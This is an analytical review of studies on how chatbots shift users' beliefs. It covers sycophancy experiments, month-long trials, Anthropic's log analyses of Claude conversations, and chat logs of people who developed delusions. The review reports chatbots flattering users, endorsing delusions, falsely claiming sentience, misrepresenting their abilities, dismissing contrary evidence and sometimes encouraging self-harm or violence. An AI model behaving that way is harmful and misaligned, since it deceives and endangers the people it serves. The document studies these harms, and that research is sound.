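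The studies also used different measures. Rathje and colleagues recorded attitudes and certainty, while Conlon and Schwardmann's main result concerns choices. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants how certain they were of their final choice, and found that certainty had risen by 0.14 standard deviations on objective tasks and 0.12 on subjective ones. Participants' choices therefore moved closer together while their certainty increased. Conlon and Schwardmann interpret the added certainty as a sign that participants found the advice informative. That is reasonable for the ordinary chatbot, but the more sycophantic one increased certainty more and reduced errors less, although not all estimates of the difference in errors were significant. Some of the certainty may therefore have come from reassurance. On a separate measure, the ordinary chatbot did not significantly change participants'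 confidence that the right choice lay on the side they had first favoured.

How much an ordinary chatbot validates users may also depend on the subject. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their participants' default opening messages to 54 other models and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average. Cheng and colleagues found that their affirming chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did. Both chatbots could be typical for their subject if models object more readily to an investment plan than to a user's account of a quarrel. An ordinary conversation would then moderate the investor's views but leave the account of the quarrel unchallenged.

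Across these subjects, the content of a reply predicts belief change better than its tone. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, people moderated their views less when a larger share of the considerations the chatbot raised supported those views. The chatbot's general agreement predicted moderation less well, and its flattery least well. These findings are correlational, but they agree with the randomised experiments that compared facts with validation in politics, facts with rapport on conspiracy theories, and warm with neutral styles in personal conflicts.

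The experiments differ on which chatbots users prefer, again seemingly because they compared different things. In the studies by Cheng and colleagues and by Rathje and colleagues, participants preferred a validating chatbot to a critical one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with an exaggeratedly sycophantic one, and participants found the sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025) found that sycophancy made an already friendly chatbot seem less authentic and reduced trust in it. People may like agreement only until it seems insincere.

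### Prompts, payment and short exposure

In nearly all these experiments, the chatbot validated users because researchers had instructed it to. Deployed chatbots validate users because of their training, and a prompted chatbot may do so more bluntly or more constantly. Conlon and Schwardmann's exaggerated chatbot was much more sycophantic than the commercial models they tested. The two studies that compared an ordinary chatbot with a control group found no effect on political attitudes and a moderating effect on choices. These findings give less reason for alarm than the results for prompted chatbots.

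Randomising a system prompt also doesn't fix the text people read, because each live chat produces a different conversation. Only the imagined conflicts, where everyone in a condition read prepared replies, come close to estimating P(B | do(T)), the probability of a belief when people receive a given text. However, this setting was the least realistic, because the conflicts weren't the participants' own.

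The participants were mostly paid volunteers from online panels who discussed topics the researchers chose. A person who turns to a chatbot alone and upset may respond differently. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for one sign of this and found the reverse, with people who used AI at least weekly showing more moderation than those who used it less. But frequent use is not the same as emotional reliance, so the comparison is weak evidence about someone who confides in a chatbot every night.

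Exposure lasted minutes, and participants gave their main ratings straight afterwards, although the 2024 conspiracy study also checked beliefs two months later. The month-long trials test whether small shifts accumulate or fade. Newer models have since replaced those used in the experiments, which included GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5. This matters more for findings about how often a chatbot endorses a user's bad behaviour, which can change with each release, than for findings about how people respond to a particular text, which should not depend on which model wrote it.

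### Strengthening a belief and weakening one

The best evidence on which parts of a reply change beliefs comes from Costello and colleagues, who studied how chatbots weaken false beliefs. People worry about chatbots strengthening false beliefs, which could work differently for several reasons.

One is the scale, because participants began at about 80 out of 100, which left four times as much room to fall as to rise. The fall from 80.5 to 65.9 divides the odds by 2.1. Equally strong evidence in the other direction would multiply them by 2.1 but raise belief only to 89.8, a change of 9.3 points instead of 14.6. A smaller rise in an experiment on strengthening beliefs therefore wouldn't mean that people had responded less to the evidence.

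A model also has more accurate evidence to draw on when it argues against a false belief than when it supports one. Against a claim that the moon landings were faked, it can cite many specific facts that the believer may never have seen. To support the claim, it has to select misleading facts or invent them, and a committed believer may already know the ones it selects. Facts could therefore matter less when a model strengthens a belief, and approval could matter more.

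People may also examine arguments less closely when they already agree with them. Participants saw chatbots that disagreed with them as biased and chatbots that validated them as fair, so they may need good evidence only when an argument goes against their view. But *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that participants shifted their opinions more after talking to an opposing chatbot than to a reinforcing one, even though they trusted the opposing one less.

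*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, suggests that people with extreme views may come to hold them more strongly when a chatbot disagrees. Costello and colleagues found no such effect on average, and belief fell even among the fifth of participants who were most convinced at the start. The chatbots in the crowdsourced study argued from political values, which may provoke more resistance than facts do.

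The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues directly tested the strengthening of beliefs, and facts again mattered more than validation. It covered public controversies for which one-sided facts are easy to find. For a private belief, such as a user's belief that a neighbour is spying on her, there are no published facts to draw on, and the chatbot can only interpret and elaborate on what she tells it. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, proposes that feeling understood and validated may itself draw people in, whatever the content of the belief. None of these experiments tested that proposal on a private belief or over more than one conversation.

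## Long experiments: what weeks of use add

A single conversation can show that a reply changes a belief, but not what happens to that belief when the person comes back the next day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each daily chat makes a user 2 points surer on a 100-point scale. After the first chat she is 2 points surer whether or not the gain will fade, but the later totals differ widely. If nothing fades, she is 56 points surer after 28 chats. If she keeps nine tenths of her accumulated gain from one day to the next, it levels off at about 20 points, and if she keeps half, it levels off at 4.

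With repeated use, a user may also tire of praise that pleased her at first, or come to trust a chatbot that has often been right. She may tell it more about herself, which gives it more to affirm. Only experiments with repeated sessions can detect these changes, and few such experiments measure beliefs. Of the four compared here, only the smallest had people rate specific claims before and after talking to the chatbot.

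| Experiment | People analysed | Contact with the chatbot | Main measures | Specific belief rated before and after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 67 | 3 sessions over 4 weeks | Telling real news from fake | Yes, within each session |
| Relationship advice | 992 | 5 consecutive days | Closeness, disclosure, attitudes to advice | No |
| Companion users | 110, falling to 84 | 4 weekly sessions | Views of the chatbot | No |
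| Daily ChatGPT use | 981 | 28 days | Loneliness, dependence, choice of confidant | No |

### Corrected beliefs without new skills

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fabricated, in sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants first judged four items alone and rated their confidence. They then discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which could search the web and had instructions to argue for the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

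Talking to the AI raised accuracy by 21.3 percentage points on average. Participants who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81 per cent of conversations, and those who started with the right one kept it in 99 per cent. The researchers had removed six items that the AI misjudged in testing, so its advice was unusually reliable.

The improvement did not carry over to new items. Accuracy on the unaided items at the end of the session was 15.3 points lower at week 4 than at week 0. Almost all of the decline was on fabricated items, while accuracy on real ones stayed about the same. Accuracy at the start of the session, before any contact with the AI, fell by 6.8 points over the same four weeks, which could be due to chance.

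The researchers suggest that participants came to depend on the AI, but they also mention fatigue. Either could explain the difference between the start and end of the session, since someone who has just discussed four news items may be tired or may have stopped checking for herself. The later fakes may also have been harder to spot. No group judged the news for a month without AI, so we can't confidently attribute the decline to the AI. There is stronger evidence that a month of correct answers did not noticeably improve people's own judgement.

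Participants also agreed with the AI more as the weeks passed. Agreement, measured using lists of phrases such as "you're right", rose from 20.9 per cent at week 0 to 28.5 per cent at week 4. (The paper sometimes gives the starting figure as 23.0 per cent, without explanation, but reports its significance test alongside the 20.9.) This may reflect growing trust, but the AI's behaviour also changed. Its rate of questioning participants fell from 36.0 to 24.7 per cent by week 2 and stayed near that level, while phrases that presented its own reasoning became more common, so participants had more assertions to agree with.

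Participants' comments about the AI give some support to the idea of growing trust. One complained at week 0 that it cited no sources, but said at week 4 that it had taught them to compare several. Rani and colleagues placed 18 of the 67 participants in the group whose confidence in the AI grew. But the grouping is loose, because the paper uses the same participant's comments to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

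If trust does grow, it matters most when the chatbot is wrong. The experiment couldn't test this, because the researchers had removed the items the AI got wrong. A future version could include a few wrong verdicts in the first and last sessions and compare how often people accept them.

At weeks 2 and 4, participants also judged two items from the previous session again. These repeated items could have shown whether a belief that the AI had corrected stayed corrected for two weeks, but the researchers left them out of their analysis. The best evidence that such corrections last is still the two-month follow-up in the 2024 conspiracy study.

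### Closeness, disclosure and memory

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot that remembers its users wins more of their trust than one that starts afresh each day. The Google DeepMind team randomly assigned 992 people to one of three chatbots. Each person talked to it about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days.

- The control chatbot kept no information between sessions.
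- The memory chatbot received a summary of the participant's earlier conversations.
- The survey chatbot received a profile based on a questionnaire that the participant had completed before the study.

Participants felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points between the first and fifth sessions. They also rated their conversations as deeper and more intimate, and the chatbot as more competent and useful. They showed no sign of tiring of it within five days, although the analysis included only people who completed every session.

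Personalisation had no detectable effect on closeness or on how intimate people found their conversations. Participants did notice it, rating both personalised chatbots as much more tailored to them than the control. The researchers chose a sample size to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, so they may have missed smaller ones. Still, the result agrees with an earlier trial in which researchers steered a model's internals and found that the model's memory of past chats had no effect on users' social and emotional health.

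Participants may have told the memory chatbot more about themselves without feeling that they were being more intimate. Akbulut and colleagues counted the pieces of personal information in participants' messages and found that the count rose by about 0.16 per session with the control chatbot and 0.25 with the memory chatbot. This was one of many exploratory comparisons, and the difference in average counts (3.34 against 3.04) narrowly missed significance after correction. If this effect is real, questionnaires alone would not detect it.

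Extra disclosure could strengthen the loop between user and chatbot, because a chatbot that knows a user's worries and opinions can shape its replies to fit them. The researchers suggest that personalisation and sycophancy may compound each other, but they did not vary sycophancy. They also did not ask whether anyone's view of a partner or friend had changed, although five days of relationship advice gave them a good opportunity to do so.

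Personalisation initially made people less willing to take a chatbot's advice. After the first session, participants with either personalised chatbot reported being 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less willing than the control group. One explanation the researchers offer is that a chatbot that already knows things about a person can seem presumptuous. That can't explain the result for the memory chatbot, which had nothing to remember on the first day. But its instructions told it to personalise, and the researchers acknowledge that this difference in wording may be responsible.

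Five days may be too short to capture how relationships with chatbots develop. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had existing users of the AI companion services Replika or Character.ai talk to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, participants saw the new chatbot differently from their own companion, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge.

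The third week was also the third conversation, so the change could depend on the number of chats rather than the passage of time. Almost a quarter of participants had left by the fourth week, and those who stayed may have liked the new chatbot more. Even so, a one-session study would have found the initial difference but missed the convergence.

### Whom people choose to confide in

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of the long experiments by number of conversations, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Participants used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine groups, each combining a format (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they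 liked).

The four main outcomes were loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it, none of which is a belief. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but socialised slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so something else, such as the holidays, could have caused either change.

By the end of the study, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose month was going badly might have talked more, so this doesn't show that longer use caused the harm. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so they couldn't detect earlier changes in it.

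Text users were slightly lonelier and more dependent than voice users who spent the same time with the chatbot. The text version also validated users' feelings more often, in 15.5 per cent of its messages compared with 10.7 per cent for the expressive voice and 8.7 per cent for the neutral one. This may not explain why text users were lonelier and more dependent, because text differed from voice in many other ways. For example, people can type about private matters in places where they would not discuss them aloud.

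The trial offers little evidence about habituation. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, close to the minimum the study required, and this changed little over the month. Because they were paid to complete a daily task, their usage doesn't show whether they would otherwise have lost interest or come to want more.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed another outcome from the same 981 people. At the start and end of the month, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with a chatbot, a human or both. The table shows the percentage who gave each answer.

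| Assigned topic | Chose a chatbot, start → end | Chose a human, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6 → 43.2 | 82.6 → 72.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9 → 34.4 | 80.5 → 75.1 |
| Non-personal | 20.2 → 19.0 | 83.1 → 81.6 |
| Everyone | 25.4 → 31.9 | 82.1 → 76.5 |

Topics were assigned at random, so this is good evidence that personal conversations made people more willing to confide in a chatbot. The groups started from different levels, but the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Compared with non-personal conversations, personal ones roughly tripled the odds of choosing a chatbot at the end and cut the odds of choosing a human by 44 per cent. Open-ended conversations had a significant effect on choosing a chatbot but not on choosing a human.

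Shi and colleagues had found a similar shift in two short experiments. After five minutes of talking about an emotional experience, 70.1 per cent of people assigned to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those assigned to a stranger. The month-long trial makes it less likely that the shift was only a passing reaction to a pleasant chat. But participants answered the final question on day 28, just after their daily chats ended, so nobody knows whether the preference outlasts regular use.

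The preference could affect beliefs indirectly, because people who confide in a chatbot instead of a friend lose an independent check on what they believe. But participants only reported whom they would choose, and the study did not track whom they turned to in daily life.

Validation may contribute to the shift. For each standard deviation increase in how often the chatbot validated their feelings, participants had 1.98 times the odds of choosing a chatbot at the end. But sharing problems predicted the choice almost as strongly (1.91), and people who share problems receive more validation. To separate the two, researchers would have to keep the topic constant and randomly assign how much the chatbot validates.

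### Who stays, and what else they use

Randomised groups can become less alike during a trial if different kinds of people drop out of each. Suppose 1,000 people talk to a validating chatbot and 1,000 to a challenging one, and half of each group is certain of some false belief. Neither chatbot changes anyone's mind, but 100 of the certain people find the challenging one annoying and leave. Of the 900 who remain in that group, 400 are certain, or 44 per cent, while the validating group is still at 50 per cent. The chatbots therefore appear to have had different effects, although neither had any.

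Uneven dropout can happen even within minutes, as in the number puzzle, where one group was missing far more final ratings than another. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, about 10 per cent of the people who completed the first session did not finish the fifth, and dropout did not differ significantly between groups.

The 28-day trial lost many more people. Of the 2,539 who enrolled, 1,394 completed the four weeks and the researchers analysed 981, or 39 per cent. They excluded 644 people for missing daily tasks and 101 for using the chatbot too little. The results therefore describe people who will talk to a chatbot every day when asked, and may not apply to those who lose interest. The researchers also excluded 29 people who typed although they had been assigned to a voice, a rule that could remove people only from the voice groups. That is too few to matter much, but any exclusion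 based on behaviour after assignment can undo the randomisation. It is safer to ask everyone who leaves for a final rating and analyse them in their assigned group.

Another problem is that assigning personal topics exposes people to more emotional conversation than they would seek for themselves. In the 28-day trial, 43.1 per cent of conversations in the personal group concerned emotional support, compared with 9.6 per cent in the group that chose its own topics. Assigned topics may also miss the conversations that matter most for belief, because a participant assigned to reflect on what she is grateful for isn't asking whether her neighbour is spying on her. For a trial of belief, researchers could instead start from something each participant already believes, as Costello and colleagues did with conspiracy theories.

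Participants may also use other chatbots. At the start of the 28-day trial, about 35 per cent said they used assistants such as Gemini or Claude more than a few times a week. If four in ten members of a control group talk to a similar chatbot anyway, a true effect of 10 points will appear to be about 6. Akbulut and colleagues adjusted for outside use and their results held, but heavy chatbot users differ from others in ways that an adjustment can miss. Hwang and colleagues studied outside use directly and found that participants' views of their own companion chatbots predicted how they saw the new one.

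A company can also update a commercial chatbot during a trial. If every group receives the new version on the same day, comparisons between groups remain fair, but changes over time become hard to interpret. Users might agree with the chatbot more because they trust it more or because the new version is more persuasive. Researchers can avoid this by running one fixed copy of an open-weight model throughout, and by checking for changes in the chatbot's messages as well as in the user's behaviour.

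### Harms too rare for a trial

Suppose a chatbot causes a delusion in 1 in 1,000 users during a trial, and nobody else develops one. If 1,000 of the trial's 2,000 participants are in the chatbot group, the researchers should expect one case, but there is a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that they will see none.

One case would prove little, because it could have occurred in either group. If six cases occur by chance in two equal groups, the probability that all six fall in the same group is 2 × 0.5⁶, or 3.1 per cent. For five cases, it is 6.3 per cent. By the usual 5 per cent standard, the researchers need at least six cases in the chatbot group if the control group has none. If they expect one case, the probability of six or more is about 1 in 1,700.

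Researchers would need about 7,900 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of seeing at least six cases, even assuming that delusions never occur without the chatbot. If 1 in 1,000 people would develop delusions anyway and the chatbot doubles that risk, each group needs about 23,500 people. Screening out people with a history of psychosis, which may be ethically necessary, could make cases even rarer.

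A trial with no cases would not show that the chatbot is safe. If the true rate were 3 in 1,000, a trial of 1,000 users would still have a 5 per cent chance of including no cases. At that rate, there would be 300,000 cases among 100 million users.

A trial of 2,000 people can detect much smaller effects when they are widespread than when they are rare. With 1,000 people in each group, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations in average certainty. But if one user in 1,000 becomes 3 standard deviations more certain and nobody else changes, the average rises by only 0.003 standard deviations. Researchers need case reports and deployment logs to study such users.

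## What deployment logs show

Logs cover people whom trials miss, including those who talk to a chatbot alone for months and develop a delusion. Anthropic's staff have counted worrying exchanges in more than a million conversations with its chatbot, Claude. University researchers have examined nearly 400,000 messages from the logs of 19 people who came to harm.

### A million and a half conversations

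In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer website, dated 12 to 19 December 2025, for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They rated the risk to beliefs, which they call "reality distortion potential", on a four-level scale.

| Level | What Claude does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings |
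| Mild | Is sycophantic, or leaves a minor factual error unchallenged |
| Moderate | Validates a questionable belief, leaves a misperception unchallenged or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms a delusional belief or supplies fabricated information |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded conversations that were irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the rest and described what happened in them. A program then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. This method, called Clio, let the researchers work from counts and summaries instead of users' chats, and they state that they viewed no user data without permission.

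People labelled an evaluation set to check the models. Opus 4.5 came within one level of the human rating more than 95 per cent of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because rating a severe case as moderate counts as a success. The smaller model kept almost 90 per cent of the conversations that should have gone forward, so it lost more than one in ten.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations.

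Opus 4.5 also searched the moderate and severe cases for signs that the user had adopted a false belief. It found them in 0.048 per cent of all conversations, or about 720. Some of these were moderate cases, so they are not a subset of the 0.076 per cent. The signs included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" and actions such as ending a relationship. Most of these users kept expressing the belief and showed no regret.

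The researchers consider 0.048 per cent a probable lower bound, because people can adopt a belief without telling the chatbot. But the figure could also be too high, because a user who writes "this makes so much sense" may just be polite or may have held the belief already. Even a low rate of false positives can also inflate the figure when real cases are rare. Suppose 50 conversations in 100,000 contain a real case and the classifier finds them all, but it also wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 of the others. It then flags about 50 more, so about half of its flags are wrong. The researchers warn against reading their rates as precise.

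### What the flagged conversations contain

The researchers examined summaries of 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked misleading users, followed by false precision, in which it gave specific answers to questions that nobody could answer. Claude rarely invented information outright. The claims were most often about what a third party thought or felt.

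Those topics differ from the ones in most experiments. Facts mattered more than validation when people discussed gun control or conspiracy theories, but a chatbot has no published facts about what someone's sister privately thinks. The experiments on personal quarrels are more similar, and in those, simply telling users they were right may have been enough to change their views. The logs show that validation is common in these conversations, but they can't show that it changed anyone's mind.

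The logs do show the third link of the loop, in which the user's belief shapes the next message. In most of the 7,200 conversations, the potential for distortion grew as they went on. Users typically asked for validation, received it and built on it, rarely testing their ideas against anything else. The potential for distortion grew less when users asked for moral verdicts ("am I wrong?"), because they kept asking for similar judgements without building anything more elaborate on them.

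The risk varied by topic, which an average over all conversations doesn't show. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk to beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. Rates were also higher when the user seemed vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude or dependent on it. That association is harder to interpret, because one model made all the ratings for a conversation from the same transcript and may have rated disturbing conversations high on every scale.

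### What users approve of

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had an above-average share of thumbs up, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice, and these users often said they regretted what they had done.

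Users who don't know they have been misled have no reason to rate the chatbot lower for it. This fits the experiments in which people preferred validating chatbots and thought them unbiased. But the people who leave ratings may differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more sceptical reply. Some may have given high ratings because the chatbot comforted them.

Developers who train models on such ratings could reward distortion. To test this, the researchers examined a preference model, which scores candidate replies during training as a stand-in for human judgement. They had Claude Opus 4.5 draft 3,600 conversations that might lead a model to give a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. They then sampled 32 replies to each and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as replies picked at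 random, so the preference model neither discouraged such replies nor favoured them as strongly as the thumbs data might suggest.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply from about June 2025. Anthropic had just released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took several months. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started leaving ratings. The models and their users changed together, so researchers can't separate these explanations using the logs.

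### A later sample, and a missing comparison

For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, kept roughly 639,000 from unique users, and used a classifier to find those in which people wanted personal guidance. Claude behaved sycophantically in 9 per cent of the guidance conversations, according to results quoted on Willison's weblog (2026). The rate was 25 per cent in conversations about relationships and 38 per cent in those about spirituality.

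The 9 per cent is compatible with the much smaller figures from December because it is a share of guidance conversations only and the classifier covered milder behaviour. The criteria were whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.7, whose training included data on relationship guidance, was sycophantic half as often on that subject as Opus 4.6.

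Neither analysis measures sycophancy in the strict sense, which requires comparing the model's replies with and without the user's opinion in the message. A log contains only the reply to the message the user sent. If Claude tells a user that her partner sounds unkind, it may be deferring to her, or it may say the same to anyone who describes those events. To find out, researchers would have to remove her opinion from the logged conversation and run it through a model again.

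In both samples, the analysts also looked at each conversation separately. If a person talks to Claude every night for three months, their conversations appear as unrelated records, or only one appears if the analysts keep one conversation per user. Researchers need a person's whole conversation history to see a belief develop.

### Nineteen histories

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained chat histories for 19 people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Some answered a survey, and others came through journalists or a support group, the Human Line Project. Each log came from someone who reported psychological harm, or from a family member, and the researchers excluded logs with no evidence of delusion. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067.

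After the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly, one user came to believe they could see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another began by writing a screenplay, became attached to a character and fell in love with the chatbot that played the part. A third showed the chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances that contradicted its claims to be sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that was being suppressed. One user died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

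The team defined 28 kinds of message, called codes, such as "the chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient". A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored how well each code fitted every message, using the three messages before it as context. The researchers then labelled 560 test judgements themselves, 20 for each code. The table gives the average rate across users, so that the heaviest users don't dominate. It also gives the number of test messages that the model flagged and most human raters accepted.

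| Code | Share of that speaker's messages | Flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
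| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| User expresses romantic interest in the chatbot | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |

These small tests suggest that the figure for claims of sentience is fairly reliable, but the figure for grand significance could be several times too high. Across all codes, the model's coding matched the human majority 77.9 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.566 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Human raters agreed with each other only slightly more, scoring 0.613 on a related measure, so part of the problem is that the codes are hard to apply.

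The logs also lack a comparison group of similar people who came to no harm, so nobody can tell which of these rates are unusual. The affirmation rate of 65 per cent, for example, may be just as high for a student who asks for help with an essay.

Moore and colleagues also examined how the chatbots responded to users in crisis. They confirmed by hand 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm after 56.4 per cent of these and encouraged or facilitated it after 9.9 per cent. After 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence in 16.7 per cent of cases and encouraged it in 33.3 per cent. (One passage gives 17 per cent for encouragement, apparently confusing the two figures.) These rates depend on very few people, since only three users sent five or more messages about suicide or self-harm and only two sent five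 or more about violence.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The user's message may have prompted these replies, but the subject of the conversation can produce the same pattern. Suppose romance comes up in only one conversation in ten, and half of the chatbot's messages in those conversations are romantic whatever the user has just written. Then 5 per cent of its messages overall are romantic, and three picked at random from all conversations have a 14 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³) of including at least one romantic message. For three messages from the romantic conversations, the chance is 87.5 per cent (1 − 0.5³), about six times as high, even though no message has influenced another.

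After a romantic message, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they did after other messages at the same relative position in the conversation. Romance may keep people talking, or people may become romantic in conversations that would have been long anyway.

### Four pathways of influence

Mehta and colleagues, an overlapping team, analysed the order of messages in almost the same logs to find out who was influencing whom. They gave each message a single yes-or-no label for whether it endorsed a delusion. 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' messages did, compared with 15.3 per cent of the users'.

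In their statistical model, a delusional message makes later ones more likely along four pathways: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, from the user to the user's own later messages, and from the chatbot to its own later messages. For the chatbot's next message,

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁ × z₁ + β₂ × z₂

Here α is the chatbot's baseline, z₁ is the influence stored up from the user's delusional messages, and z₂ is the influence stored up from the chatbot's own. Each β is the strength of a pathway. An equation of the same form predicts the user's next message. Before each turn, the stored influence on every pathway changes by the rule

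new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + number of new delusional messages from the source)

Influence fades at a decay rate λ, so its half-life is 0.693 / λ turns, where a turn is one message by the speaker being influenced. All stored influence resets to zero when a new conversation begins.

In the table, the total is the combined influence of one delusional message on all later turns, calculated from the strength and decay rate. The last column gives the researchers' estimate, in log-odds, of the influence acting on an average message.

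| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Total from one message | Average in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 4.0 | 1.09 |

Influence decays once before the next reply, which reduces the strength of 5.68 to 1.25. With average baselines and no earlier delusional messages, one delusional message from the user raises the chance that the chatbot's next reply endorses a delusion from about 7 to 21 per cent. One from the chatbot raises the corresponding chance for the user's next message from about 5 to 8 per cent.

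The user's influence on the chatbot then fades faster than the chatbot's influence on the user. On the second turn the contributions are 0.28 from user to chatbot and 0.22 from chatbot to user, and on the third they are 0.06 and 0.09. The two are equal after about 2.3 turns (ln(5.68 / 1.25) / (1.51 − 0.86), where 1.51 and 0.86 are the decay rates). Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong but brief effect on chatbots, while chatbots have a longer-lasting effect on users. That is correct, but both effects are small by the third turn, when a contribution of 0.09 raises the odds by only about 10 per cent.

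One user message has a larger total effect on the chatbot than one chatbot message has on the user. On average, though, the chatbots' messages combined had more influence on users than users' messages had on chatbots, probably because the chatbots produced about twice as many delusional messages. The difference between these two averages is uncertain because their margins of error overlap.

### The chatbot's influence on itself

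The clearest result is that the chatbots' earlier messages had the largest accumulated influence on their own later ones. This influence fades slowly, and many earlier messages contribute to it. One delusional message contributes 4.0 in total, and 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' messages were delusional, which implies an average influence of about 1.1, close to the researchers' figure. For about a quarter of chatbot messages, the influence of the chatbot's own earlier messages alone multiplied the odds of endorsing a delusion by more than seven. Users' influence on their own later messages was that strong for only 2.8 per cent of user messages.

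Suppose a chatbot has endorsed a delusion in every reply for a long stretch, and the user then sends a message that doesn't endorse one. Using the average estimates, the chance that the chatbot's next reply endorses a delusion is still 81 per cent. That chance falls to 62 per cent after one reply that doesn't endorse a delusion, and to 18 per cent after five in a row, which is still more than double the baseline.

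An obvious explanation is that a model's earlier replies are part of its input. If it has already called the user a prophet, its next reply has to continue from that statement. Mehta and colleagues therefore want safety tests to check whether a chatbot can recover from a bad reply as well as avoid giving one.

The finding also matters for research on model internals. Chen and colleagues found opinion heads, which carry information from the user's message to the reply. If a chatbot's own words keep a delusion going, disabling those heads might weaken the start of a spiral but not affect how it continues.

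Lu and colleagues' work on persona drift suggests the opposite, because the user's latest message predicted much of a model's position on the Assistant Axis. Both results could be true, since a model's position on that axis is not the same as endorsing a delusion, and the users in that study were language models, which may not have pressed one belief for hundreds of messages.

### Prediction is not causation

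The case for a two-way loop rests on comparing Mehta and colleagues' full model with a version that leaves out the pathway from chatbot to user. The reduced version assumes that users drive their own delusions and chatbots merely echo them. The full model fitted significantly better, which is evidence of Granger causality. One series Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past provides.

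The improvement is statistically clear, but in a sample of about 181,000 user messages even a small improvement can be. On average, the full model assigned a probability about 0.8 per cent higher to what the user did. A real but modest influence would produce a result like this, but something other than influence might too.

Labeling errors alone could create the pattern. The classifier missed about one in five of the user messages that human raters considered delusional. For example, a user might hint at being watched in a message that the classifier misses. The chatbot replies that the watchers are real, the user then says so outright, and the classifier catches both of these messages. The chatbot's message would be the first one labeled delusional and would appear to have led to the user's, although it only repeated what the user already believed.

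The opposite error is also common. About a third of the user messages that the classifier marked as delusional were not delusional, according to a majority of the human raters. The statistical model assumes every label is correct, so its margins of error are too narrow.

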